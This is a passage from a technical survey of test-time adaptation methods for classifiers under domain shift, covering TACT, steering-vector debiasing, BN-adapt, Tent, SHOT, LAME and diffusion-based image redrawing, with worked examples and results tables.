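If the components of airline reviews range from 2 to 6, a vector with components set to 0 doesn't look like source data. It doesn't represent a review without a domain either, because every review comes from some domain. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, tests LEACE, a formula that deletes everything a linear classifier could use to predict a concept. To avoid this problem, the benchmark applies LEACE only to a disease-detection dataset, where zero naturally means that the patient doesn't have the symptom.

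Deletion may still help because, unlike the mean shift, it can change how the reviews are ranked. With a linear head, the mean shift adds $7\,(w \cdot v)$ to every score, while deletion subtracts $(h \cdot v)(w \cdot v)$, which differs from review to review. As with the affine map, this helps if the variation along $v$ is specific to films and does harm if it reflects the writer's opinion.

The component along $v$ need not be set to 0. During training, it contributed $4\,(w \cdot v)$ to the average score, and the head learned its threshold with that contribution included. Setting the component to 4 for every input would remove the same variation without effectively moving the threshold, but this requires knowing the source mean.

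Researchers who switch off parts of a network to see what they do must also choose between setting values to zero and setting them to their means. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that zero can be a highly unusual value and so act as a strong signal to later parts of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that replacing a value with its mean deletes only what varies between inputs. But in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means.

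*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) shows how removal and replacement are related. An ideal removal would use a separate invertible map for each domain to send its vectors to one shared distribution. A film review and its airline counterpart would then have the same erased vector. Erasing the domain from the film review and then applying the inverse of the airline map would give the counterfactual. In the simplest case, this means subtracting the target mean and adding the source mean, which is the mean shift. Deleting a component is not invertible, so the remaining vector does not determine a particular airline review.

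### How TACT chooses what to delete

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, introduced TACT, which finds the directions to delete by altering the test input itself. If a change to an image leaves the object intact but changes the representation, the change in the representation probably reflects something the classifier should ignore. TACT works as follows:

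1. Make $n$ altered copies of the test input, with changes that should not affect its class. For a tissue image, this could mean varying the colour of the stain.
2. Compute the representations of the original and the copies, and apply *principal component analysis*. This finds the direction $e_1$ along which they vary most, then the direction $e_2$ of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on.
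3. Delete the components of the original representation $z$ along the top $m$ directions:
$$\hat z = z - \sum_{i=1}^{m} (z \cdot e_i)\,e_i.$$
4. Do the same to each *class prototype* $q_j$, the weight vector that stands for class $j$ in the linear head.
5. Average the trimmed prototypes over the batch and over all batches so far, which gives $\bar q_j$.
6. Predict the class with the largest dot product $\hat z \cdot \bar q_j$.

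TACT needs no source data and no average over the target domain. It can find directions from a single input, so it depends much less on batches than the mean shift does. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of objects, its accuracy was 43.53% with batches of one image and 43.59% with batches of 64.

Step 3 removes more than the variation between the copies. If the copies have values of 9, 10 and 11 along $e_1$, they differ by at most 2, but the edit removes each copy's entire value, including anything useful that all the copies share along that direction.

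For a single input, step 4 has no effect by itself. The trimmed representation has no component along the deleted directions, so trimming a prototype doesn't change their dot product. The effect comes from the averaging in step 5. If TACT has deleted a direction for three quarters of the inputs, the averaged prototypes keep only a quarter of their weight along it. The head then relies less on that direction even for an input whose own copies didn't vary along it. All batches count equally in this average, so after 100 batches a new one contributes only about 1%. This makes the estimate stable but slow to adapt when the stream changes.

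### When trimming corrects an error and when it causes one

Liu and colleagues prove three propositions for the two-class case. They split the score into the part from the deleted directions and the part from the rest.

- **Correcting an error:** trimming corrects a wrong prediction if the deleted part favoured the wrong class and the remaining part favours the right one. They also require the deleted part to have been the larger of the two, but this follows from the prediction having been wrong.
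- **Preserving causal information:** suppose an ideal classifier, which uses only causal features, classifies the original representation correctly. It also classifies the trimmed one correctly if the deleted part told it nothing, misled it, or supported the right class by less than the total score. In all three cases, the remaining part still favours the right class.
- **Keeping a correct answer:** a correct prediction survives if the deleted part contributed nothing to it or counted against it. If the deleted part supported it, the prediction survives provided that the ideal classifier still gets the trimmed representation right and the actual classifier agrees with it.

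To illustrate these conditions, suppose the first of two numbers describes an animal's shape and the second its background, with positive values for cow-like shapes and green fields. The score is the first number plus twice the second, and the classifier predicts "cow" when the score is above zero and "camel" when it is below.

A cow on a beach has the representation $(2, -1.5)$. Its score is $2 - 3 = -1$, so the classifier wrongly calls it a camel. Copies with altered backgrounds have the representations $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 1.5)$. They differ only in the second number, so TACT sets it to zero. The cow's representation becomes $(2, 0)$ and its score becomes 2, so the classifier correctly calls it a cow.

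A cow in a field, half hidden by a fence, might have the representation $(-0.5, 1)$. Its score is $-0.5 + 2 = 1.5$, and the classifier correctly predicts "cow". Deleting the background leaves $(-0.5, 0)$ and a score of −0.5, which changes the prediction to "camel". TACT identified the background correctly, but the background was the only evidence for the right answer. If shape is the only causal feature, the theory excludes this case because it assumes an ideal classifier that is always right.

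Badly chosen alterations can also make TACT delete a useful feature. Suppose a cow has the representation $(2, -0.5)$ and a score of 1, so the classifier labels it correctly. If the alterations distort the animal more than the background, the copies vary mainly in the first number, which represents shape, and TACT sets that number to 0. The representation becomes $(0, -0.5)$ and the score falls to −1, so the classifier labels the cow a camel.

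The propositions describe these cases accurately, but not how often each occurs. A user also can't check whether a particular input meets the conditions, because they depend on its true class.

### Results on five datasets

Liu and colleagues tested TACT on sound recordings, images and text. Birdcalls contains recordings of birds from varied environments, with 724 in the test set. Camelyon17 tests whether a classifier can recognize tumours in tissue images from different hospitals, and CivilComments tests whether it can recognize toxic comments. ImageNet-V2 is a newer collection of images for the original ImageNet classes. They used vision transformers to classify images and sound, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to classify text.

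The table compares TACT with SHOT and TAST, two methods that train part of the model during use. The Birdcalls figures are macro F1, the average F1 score over all classes. The CivilComments figures are accuracy on the group of comments with the lowest accuracy, where groups are defined by toxicity and the people mentioned. The other figures are ordinary accuracy.

| Dataset | Unadapted | TACT | SHOT | TAST | TACT-adapt |
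|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdcalls | 22.74 | 31.14 | 26.82 | 26.08 | 31.25 |
| Camelyon17 | 62.31 | 70.17 | 80.28 | 83.01 | 83.70 |
| CivilComments | 55.38 | 71.80 | 13.93 | 56.56 | 71.98 |
| ImageNet-R | 41.83 | 43.59 | 48.79 | 41.09 | 48.81 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 62.97 | 63.33 | 63.32 | 62.84 | 63.44 |

TACT outperformed the unadapted classifier on all five datasets. It also scored highest among the four gradient-free methods tested, though on Camelyon17 its lead over the next best, T3A, was only 0.2 points. On ImageNet-V2, the gain of 0.36 points amounts to 36 images out of 10,000.

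Methods that train the model can do much better or much worse than TACT. SHOT and TAST beat TACT by 10 and 13 points on Camelyon17, but SHOT reduced worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 55.38% to 13.93%. TACT didn't fail this badly on any dataset.

TACT-adapt combines the two approaches by training the model on TACT's predictions as if they were true labels. It has the best score in every row, but its training objective also includes a term taken from SHOT. On ImageNet-R it beats SHOT by 0.02 points, which is less than the variation between runs, so that result gives no evidence that trimming helped. On CivilComments it does about as well as plain TACT, while SHOT fails.

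In an ablation, Liu and colleagues tested the trimmed representations and the averaged prototypes separately. The table gives the gains, in points, over the unadapted classifier.

| Dataset | Trimmed representation only | Averaged prototypes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birdcalls | +3.17 | +4.62 | +8.40 |
| Camelyon17 | +7.12 | +2.43 | +7.86 |
| CivilComments | +12.46 | +7.03 | +16.42 |
| ImageNet-R | +1.38 | +0.41 | +1.76 |
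| ImageNet-V2 | +0.27 | +0.06 | +0.36 |

Trimming each representation provides at least three quarters of the gain everywhere except on Birdcalls, where the averaged prototypes help more.

The many altered copies make TACT slow. On Birdcalls it took 112 seconds with 128 copies per recording and 324 seconds with 512, while T3A took under 8 seconds.

### How much depends on the alterations

The largest gain came from alterations designed around a known problem. In the CivilComments training data, toxicity is correlated with mentions of certain groups of people. Liu and colleagues added a harmless sentence to each comment, such as "This is a post about women and men", chosen at random from a list that ChatGPT had written. These alterations vary the feature that misleads the classifier, and the worst-group measure is designed to expose the classifier's reliance on that feature. The gain also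 depended on the classifier, as TACT added only 2.1 points with the larger BERT model, which started at 67.62%.

Liu and colleagues didn't know what had caused the shift in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2, so they used general-purpose image alterations, and the gains there were the smallest. A poor choice of alteration can also lower accuracy. Altering only the colours reduced it to 61.88% on ImageNet-V2, a loss three times as large as the best gain.

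Alterations designed for the known shift don't always work best, however. On Camelyon17, varying the stain colour gave 70.17% accuracy, while RandomAugment, a general-purpose method, gave 79.71%. But RandomAugment worked only when TACT kept the top principal component and deleted later ones. Deleting the top component alone reduced accuracy, and Liu and colleagues suspect it contained information about the tumour. Without labels, a user would have no obvious way to discover this.

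Every method in the comparison was tuned on the test labels, as *IDANI* was in its best results. For TACT, Liu and colleagues searched eight values of $n$ and 16 of $m$, and they recommend treating the type of alteration as another setting to search over. The comparison is fair in that respect, but a user without labels should not expect to match TACT's results, which were obtained with good settings. Liu and colleagues say that the most effective way to choose the alterations is to test them on a small labelled sample from the target domain.

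Someone who can retrain the classifier could also use the alterations in training. This alone raised the scores to 29.86 on Birdcalls, 74.09 on Camelyon17 and 64.60 on CivilComments. Adding TACT to these retrained classifiers raised the scores by another 0.7, 3.2 and 4.2 points, respectively. On Camelyon17, retraining with the stain alterations was better than using them in TACT without retraining.

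### Steering vectors inside classifiers

If examples with known groups are available, one can find the unreliable direction without altering any inputs. A *steering vector* is a direction in a network's internal activations that people add, subtract or delete to change the network's output. It is usually the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of inputs. Steering vectors are best known from language models, but *IDANI*'s difference between domain means is the same kind of vector.

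Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025), in *No Training Wheels*, used steering vectors to correct bias in image classifiers. In Waterbirds, for example, classifiers often fail on the few waterbirds that appear against land. Gupta and colleagues subtracted the rare group's average activations from those of the common group within the same class. Both groups here are waterbirds, so the difference should mostly reflect the background. This avoids the problem Singh and colleagues had with tweets, where the difference between dialects also contained sentiment.

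Gupta and colleagues describe the edit as subtracting the vector, but their formula deletes the activation's component along it, as TACT does. In one version of the edit, they compute a candidate direction at each layer, pick the best with a validation set, and delete it throughout the network. In the other, they delete a separate direction at each layer and position. The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, both in percent. GDRO is a training method that minimizes the error on the worst group, and its figures come from earlier work.

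| Dataset and class used for the direction | Unedited | One direction | Separate directions | GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, waterbirds | 62.46 / 89.43 | 75.9 / 92.3 | 78.19 / 93.18 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| Waterbirds, landbirds | 62.46 / 89.43 | 76.5 / 94.1 | 83.95 / 92.49 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 47.8 / 94.9 | 64.84 / 94.15 | 62.22 / 93.47 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| UTKFace, male | 74.3 / 84.5 | 79.67 / 88.20 | 50.98 / 74.37 | 81.6 / 85.9 |
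| UTKFace, female | 74.3 / 84.5 | 76.50 / 86.09 | 47.11 / 79.16 | 81.6 / 85.9 |

CelebA and UTKFace contain photographs of faces. The CelebA task is to recognize blond hair, which is correlated with being a woman in the training data. The UTKFace task is to recognize gender, and age is the source of bias.

Deleting one direction raised worst-group accuracy in all five rows, by 2 to 17 points, without retraining. Separate directions worked better on Waterbirds but reduced worst-group accuracy on UTKFace by 23 to 27 points, possibly because some of the directions for age also carried information about gender. Gupta and colleagues also tested a text dataset, MultiNLI, but those figures are unreliable. The row for the unedited classifier repeats the one for CelebA, and another row has a worst group that is more accurate than the average, which is impossible.

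The method needs no training, but it needs group labels to compute the vectors. It therefore suits a known bias better than an unfamiliar domain, where the user has only unlabelled inputs.

On CelebA, average accuracy fell slightly while worst-group accuracy rose. *SegDebias* (2025), which corrects bias in CLIP-based classifiers, reports a similar drop on CelebA for every test-time method it compares. It attributes the drop to the many blond women in the test set, for whom the shortcut gives the right answer.

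### Learning what to put in the gap

A model can learn what should replace an unreliable feature if it has examples with and without that feature. In *Stable and Causal Inference for Discriminative Self-supervised Deep Visual Representations*, Yang, Li and Chen (2023) tried both removal and replacement on encoders trained on unlabelled images. These encoders work well under the kinds of changes seen in training, but a new viewing angle or background can still cause classification errors.

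Their removal method, Robust Dimensions, compares an ordinary image with an altered version of it. It finds the coordinates of the ordinary image's representation that contribute most to the target class's score, and keeps only those in the altered image's representation. This reduced the damage considerably on computer-generated images of objects. But the test is too favourable, because it uses the target class to choose the coordinates. Deleting coordinates that count against that class tends to raise its score whether or not they are unstable. This may be why keeping about 40% of the coordinates sometimes gave better results than the unaltered images did.

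The replacement method, Stable Inference Mapping, trains a linear layer $l$ on pairs of images to predict the difference between the ordinary and the altered representation. At test time, the classifier receives $f(x) + l(f(x))$, where $f$ is the encoder, so the method needs neither the test image's class nor an ordinary version of it. In tests on the generated images, it raised accuracy on altered images from 83.3% to 88.9% with the SimCLR encoder and by 0.9 to 4.9 points with the other four.

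The gains were smaller on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. For SimCLR, the best mapping was trained on images with altered textures and raised accuracy from 10.12% to 12.79%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that both methods are hard to use in practice because they require pairs or synthetic examples of the right kind of change.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, replace the unreliable feature earlier in the network, at the places in the image where it appears. They first measured how late in the network such an edit still works. For each image, they made a copy without a misleading cue, such as the water behind a bird. Then, at one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy. If the score for "waterbird" is 5 with the water and 2 without it, a replacement that reduces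 the score to 2.6 undoes $2.4/3 = 80\%$ of the cue's effect.

In most images, the replacement stopped working partway through the network, typically 57% to 66% of the way through. By then, information about the cue had spread to other locations. This is a problem for edits to particular locations in an image, but it doesn't rule out IDANI or TACT, which edit a final vector that combines information from the whole image.

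Their method, Evidence Reset, trains one small module to choose a layer before that point and another to reconstruct the missing activations from their surroundings. The table compares this method with removing the cue from the image itself, and the results are averages over two network designs. UrbanCars contains images of cars with misleading backgrounds and nearby objects. In "cue-aligned" images, the cue points to the right class.

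| Dataset and measure | Unedited | Cue removed from image | Evidence Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 75.8% | 85.7% | 93.8% |
| Waterbirds, cue-aligned | 98.1% | 93.0% | 97.2% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 47.7% | 63.8% | 77.3% |
| UrbanCars, cue-aligned | 98.3% | 90.7% | 96.5% |

Removing the cue from the image helped the worst group but lost 5 to 8 points on cue-aligned images. Evidence Reset helped the worst group more and lost less than 2 points. Part of this advantage may come from training, because the reconstruction module also learns from class labels and could improve classification in other ways. Evidence Reset also requires a mask that marks the cue in every test image, so the user has to know in advance what the classifier should ignore and where it is.

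## How does this compare with changing the model or the input?

The edits described so far leave the encoder's weights alone and change the numbers that pass through the network. Most other test-time methods change the network itself, and a few change the input before it reaches the network. We can sort them by what they alter:

- **The input:** Diffusion-Driven Adaptation (DDA) redraws an image to look more like the training images, and a language model can rewrite a text in the same spirit.
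- **The representation:** the mean shift, the affine map and the other edits above.
- **The normalization statistics or the weights:** BN-adapt replaces the statistics. Tent and EATA also train a few weights, while SHOT retrains the encoder.
- **The class prototypes:** T3A moves the vectors that stand for the classes.
- **The output probabilities:** LAME corrects the predictions after the network has made them.

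### Re-estimating the normalization statistics

Many image networks contain *batch-normalization* layers, which keep the activations in a standard range. For a value $x$ in one channel, such a layer computes

$$L_s(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu_s}{\sigma_s} + \beta,$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation on the training data, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learned. If the test images are foggy or noisy, their activations have a different mean and spread, and the layer's output is no longer in the range that later layers expect. BN-adapt replaces $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ with the values $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ measured on the test images.

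Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this on ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet validation images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five strengths. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%, or to 48.6% when it received only eight images at a time. For small batches they blend the two sets of statistics. With $n$ test images, the mean becomes

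$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t,$$

and the variance follows the same rule. $N$ acts like a number of imaginary source images. With $N = 16$, even a single test image was enough for an improvement.

The gain from BN-adapt depends on the kind of shift. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions together, BN-adapt hardly changed the error (61.1% before, 60.9% after), because no single mean and spread describes such a mixture. The error also stayed above 99% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because ImageNet classifiers misclassify them. They conclude that the corrupted images still contain the features the classifier relies on, while on ImageNet-A the learned features are the problem. BN-adapt also did not help networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and it made the largest of them slightly worse.

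### One change, two descriptions

BN-adapt seems to belong with the methods that change the model. But suppose we leave the layer as it was and edit its input to

$$x' = \mu_s + \sigma_s\,\frac{x - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

The original layer subtracts $\mu_s$ and divides by $\sigma_s$, which leaves $(x - \mu_t)/\sigma_t$. Its output is therefore

$$L_s(x') = \gamma\,\frac{x' - \mu_s}{\sigma_s} + \beta = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu_t}{\sigma_t} + \beta = L_t(x),$$

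where $L_t$ is the layer with the new statistics. The old layer applied to the edited value gives exactly the output of the adapted layer applied to the original value. (Real layers add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The equality still holds if $\sigma$ includes it.)

The formula for $x'$ is the same one that earlier matched the spread of a single neuron and turned 5 into 1. If $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the adapted layer turns 5 into $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$, and the original layer also turns the edited value of 1 into 3.

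A network has many batch normalization layers, so BN-adapt corresponds to an edit before each one. BN-adapt computes the statistics for each edit from activations that earlier edits have already changed, much as Lin-AcT fits its maps in order. Each edit treats the channels separately, so it ignores how they vary together.

The blended statistics also have a counterpart. If only the means differ between the domains, blending gives

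$$x' = x + \frac{n}{N+n}\,(\mu_s - \mu_t),$$

which is a mean shift with a multiplier below 1. With $N = 16$ and eight test images, the multiplier is one third. *IDANI*'s default multipliers go up to 8, so a method built on the same difference of means moves in much smaller steps when it has little data.

BN-adapt can be described either as changing the model or as building a counterfactual representation. Like the mean shift, it goes wrong when one class dominates a batch, as Zhang and colleagues found with class-sorted images.

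### Training weights during use

Tent starts from the same re-estimated statistics and then trains $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in every normalization layer, which together make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, had no labels to train on, so they minimized the *entropy* of the predictions,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. Entropy measures uncertainty. A prediction of 50% dog and 50% cat has an entropy of 0.69, and one of 90% and 10% has 0.33. Lowering it makes sense because confident predictions tend to be correct more often. After predicting each batch, Tent takes one gradient step, which affects the next batch.

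On ImageNet-C, the error was 49.9% with new statistics alone and 44.0% with Tent. A classifier trained on photographs of house numbers misread 18.2% of handwritten digits before adaptation and 10.0% after. For a classifier trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Entropy is a flawed goal because a network can reach zero entropy by giving every input the same class with complete confidence. Varied batches discourage this, since all the images share the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$. In *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) ran Tent on images sorted by class. Entropy fell as intended, but accuracy collapsed at two of three learning rates. They attribute this to several batches of one class pushing the decision boundary so far that the next class falls on the wrong side.

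EATA tries to make such training safer. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, found that training on the most uncertain images can lower accuracy, so EATA skips images whose entropy exceeds a threshold. It also skips images whose predictions resemble the average of those it has already used. A penalty,

$$\sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{o})^2,$$

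keeps each trained weight $\theta_i$ near its original value $\theta_i^{o}$, with a larger $\omega_i$ for weights that matter more. The penalty addresses *forgetting*, the loss of accuracy on ordinary source images after adaptation. To calculate $\omega_i$, EATA's official code used clean ImageNet images, as *RDumb* (2023) points out, although the method is supposed to work without data from the source domain.

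SHOT changes far more of the network. *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020) introduced it as a way to keep the trained head and retrain the encoder until the target representations suit that head. Its main objective is to maximize

$$H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average } H(\text{prediction}).$$

The first term rewards variety, and the second rewards confidence, as in Tent. With fully confident predictions, the objective would be 0 if SHOT called every image a dog, and 0.69 if it called half of them dogs and half cats. This rules out Tent's worst solution, giving every image the same label, but it can also push the predictions towards equal class proportions even when the real ones are uneven. SHOT adds *pseudo-labels*, the model's own predictions treated as if they were true labels, and normally trains on the whole target set for several rounds.

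### Where the distinction is real

One can describe Tent's trained weights as an edit too. If training has changed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to $\gamma'$ and $\beta'$, the original layer gives the same output when it receives

$$x'' = \mu_s + \sigma_s\left(\frac{\gamma'}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{x - \mu_t}{\sigma_t} + \frac{\beta' - \beta}{\gamma}\right),$$

as long as $\gamma$ isn't zero. But these edited values no longer have the source mean and spread. Tent arrives at them because they make the classifier more confident, so it would be a stretch to call them counterfactual.

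The more important difference is that Tent's predictions depend on every earlier batch, while an edit with fixed means treats a film review the same way whatever came before it. Each Tent update depends on the predictions of a model that earlier updates have already changed, so mistakes can reinforce one another. A running mean of the representations also depends on earlier inputs, but not on the classifier's predictions.

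However, a method can change the weights without keeping information from earlier inputs. MEMO, a method related to Tent, trains the network on altered copies of a single image, makes its prediction and then restores the original weights. FOA edits activations instead of weights, but it carries an average forward to later inputs.

Input-specific edits also differ from a change to the model. New batch-normalization statistics apply the same map to every image in the batch. Style shifting and the energy-based updates move each image differently, so reproducing them would require a different set of normalization parameters for each image.

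By retraining the encoder, SHOT could in principle separate two reviews that used to map to the same vector, which no edit to the encoder's output can do.

### Moving the prototypes or correcting the output

T3A, introduced in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization* (Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2021), leaves the encoder frozen and changes how its representations are classified. It groups the representations of the test inputs by the class that the original classifier predicts, then averages each group to get a new prototype $c_k$ for each class $k$. It then assigns each input to the class with the nearest prototype, without needing gradients at any step.

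Suppose the new domain adds the same vector $\delta$ to every representation. Prototypes computed from target inputs then move by $\delta$ too, and

$$\|(h + \delta) - (c_k + \delta)\| = \|h - c_k\|.$$

The distances are what they would have been without the distribution shift. The mean shift moves the inputs back to the old prototypes, while T3A moves the prototypes to the inputs. T3A has an advantage if the class proportions have changed, because it averages each class separately, but this only works if most of the predicted labels are right. *BP-TTA* (2026) also uses prototypes and updates them only with high-confidence inputs to limit the damage from wrong labels.

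LAME doesn't touch the encoder or the head. Boudiaf and colleagues start from the network's predicted probabilities $q_{ik}$ for input $i$ and class $k$, and repeatedly compute

$$z_{ik} \;\propto\; q_{ik}\,\exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_{jk}\Big),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is large if inputs $i$ and $j$ have similar representations. Suppose the network gives one image a 45% probability of being a dog and 55% of being a cat, and a very similar image 90% and 10%. If $w_{ij} = 1$ and there are no other neighbours, a single update raises the first image's probability of being a dog to about 65%.

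The table gives accuracy averaged over seven test scenarios. Boudiaf and colleagues chose one set of settings for each method using the original ResNet-50 and separate validation scenarios, then applied the same settings to a second ResNet-50 from the Torchvision library. AdaBN is a form of BN-adapt, and SHOT-IM is a version of SHOT that works batch by batch.

| Method | Original ResNet-50 | Torchvision ResNet-50 |
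|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 52.07% | 53.39% |
| AdaBN | 49.31% | 50.43% |
| Tent | 49.74% | 28.54% |
| SHOT-IM | 52.11% | 50.77% |
| LAME | 55.70% | 57.74% |

The two networks have the same design and similar training, yet Tent lost 25 points on the second. LAME's lead is partly due to the choice of scenarios. In three of the seven, related images arrive together, as in video, so an image's neighbours usually share its class. In ordinary shuffled streams with balanced classes, LAME gave no benefit, and in the worst cases it scored about half a point below the unadapted network.

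### Redrawing the image

DDA moves the image itself towards the source domain. It uses a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can thereby generate new ones. In *Back to the Source*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) take a diffusion model trained only on source images and proceed as follows:

1. Add random noise to the test image $x_0$, which gives $x_N = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_N}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_N}\,\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\bar\alpha_N$ falls as the number of steps $N$ grows.
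2. Remove the noise over $N$ steps. Because the model has only seen source images, it tends to fill in the details that a source image would have.
3. After each step, compare blurred versions of the original image and the current estimate, and adjust the estimate to bring them closer. This guidance preserves the coarse structure.
4. Classify both the original and the redrawn image, average the two sets of probabilities, and predict the class with the highest average.

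The noise must be strong enough to remove the corruption but weak enough to preserve the image's class. The energy-based method had a similar trade-off in its number of steps. Averaging the classifier's probabilities for the original and redrawn images gives more influence to whichever image it is more confident about, which helps when the redrawn image is worse than the original.

The guidance relies on the domain affecting fine details and the class depending on coarse structure. Without the final averaging, guidance raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on noisy images from 19.5% to 48.7%. For one kind of blur, it lowered accuracy from 13.9% to 12.0%. Guidance also worked poorly for fog and reduced contrast, presumably because they remain in the blurred version that the guidance preserves.

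Gao and colleagues compared DDA with updates to the model on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. DDA and MEMO treat each image separately, so the order of the images doesn't affect their results. The table gives accuracy in percent, and Tent's results are for a stream that mixes all the corruptions.

| Network | Unadapted | MEMO | DDA | Tent, shuffled, batches of 64 | Tent, sorted by class, batches of 64 | Tent, shuffled, one at a time |
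|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7 | 24.7 | 29.7 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Swin-T | 33.1 | 29.5 | 40.0 | 44.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3 | 37.8 | 44.2 | 51.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

Tent gives the best result for the two newer networks when the batches are large and shuffled, and is close to useless otherwise. It fails on the ResNet-50 in every case. That network uses batch normalization, and using new normalization statistics alone reduced its accuracy to 10.3% on the mixed corruptions. The standard versions of the other two networks normalize each image separately, so a mixed batch can't distort their statistics.

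DDA is reliable but slow. It took 13.5 seconds per image, compared with 0.7 for MEMO, so the 50,000 images of a single corruption would take almost eight days on the same graphics card. A faster sampling method cut the time to 2.4 seconds but lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy to 27.0%. DDA also starts from scratch with each image, without using information from similar images it has already processed. On a second set of corruptions, chosen to be unlike the first, it raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.6 points but slightly lowered that of the other two networks.

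One advantage of redrawing the image over editing a vector is that a person can look at the new image and check whether it still shows a dog.

### Rewriting the text

For text, the equivalent is having a language model rewrite each test input. In *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024) generate several versions of a text, classify them all and combine the predictions. Their in-context prompt contains examples from the source domain. The language model has to infer how the new text differs from them, as *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explains in a later test of the same prompt. For the airline classifier, the prompt would show a few airline reviews and ask the model to rewrite the film review in that style.

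On sentiment, toxicity and news classification, the method raised BERT's accuracy on unfamiliar data by an average of 4.48 points without lowering its average accuracy on familiar data. It also beat conventional ways of varying a text. The average gain is larger than *IDANI*'s 0.25 points with default settings, although the datasets differ. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from making the texts resemble the source domain, because combining predictions over several versions of a text can help even if none of them resembles it.

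O'Brien and colleagues rewrote only the texts whose predictions had high entropy, which cut the average number of generated versions by 57.74% and kept the gains. But this method skips confident mistakes. For example, if an airline classifier labeled a film review negative with high confidence because of the word "kidnapped", the method would not rewrite the review.

### What each method needs

| Method | Source data | Test inputs needed at once | Gradients | Extra cost | Do errors accumulate? |
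|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift (*IDANI*) | Stored means, or source representations for LINEAR | Enough for a stable mean | No | Very low | No, with fixed means |
| BN-adapt | None beyond the statistics in the model | One if blended, otherwise about 8 or more | No | Low | No |
| Tent | None | A large, varied batch | Yes | One backward pass per batch | Yes |
| EATA | A few clean images in practice | A varied batch | Yes | Fewer backward computations than Tent | Less than with Tent, by design |
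| SHOT | None | Usually the whole target set | Yes | Several rounds of training | Yes, through wrong pseudo-labels |
| T3A | None | One, but it improves with more | No | Very low | Wrong labels can distort the prototypes |
| LAME | None | A batch of related inputs | No | About half Tent's total time | No |
| DDA | Needed to train the diffusion model | One | Yes, for the image | Seconds per image | No |
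| Text rewriting | A few example texts | One | No | Several language-model outputs per text | No |

### Seventy-five conditions, one at a time

Average accuracy can hide cases where adaptation does harm. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) compared BN-adapt, Tent and their own version of EATA on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five severities to small images from ten classes. They reported results separately for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, using 10,000 images per combination in batches of 200.

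On average, BN-adapt raised accuracy by 12.17 percentage points, EATA by 12.25 and Tent by 13.29. The gains were greatest where the unadapted classifier was weakest. Tent raised accuracy from 86.90% to 90.87% at the lowest severity and from 56.49% to 81.42% at the highest. Most of the benefit came from the new batch-normalization statistics, and Tent's training added only about one more point.

BN-adapt and EATA each lowered accuracy in seven of the 75 conditions, and Tent did so in six. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the unadapted classifier was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small. At the lowest brightness setting, accuracy fell by 0.79 points with BN-adapt and 1.14 with Tent.

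Guha Majumdar and Saha caution against ranking the three methods, because the confidence intervals for their average gains overlap. But those intervals mostly reflect differences between the conditions. Tent's average lead over EATA was 1.04 points, and the average absolute difference between them was 1.08. Because these figures are so close, Tent was very likely ahead in nearly every condition.

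EATA's results were almost identical to those of BN-adapt. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to EATA's filter for unreliable images, but its filter for redundant images is a more likely cause. That filter discarded any image whose predicted probabilities had a cosine similarity above 0.05 to the running average. With ten classes in roughly equal numbers, the average is about 0.1 for each class, and every prediction's similarity to it is at least $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. The filter would therefore have rejected almost every image after the first batch. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the minimum is about 0.03, so the same threshold would let some images through. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how EATA would perform with a suitable threshold.

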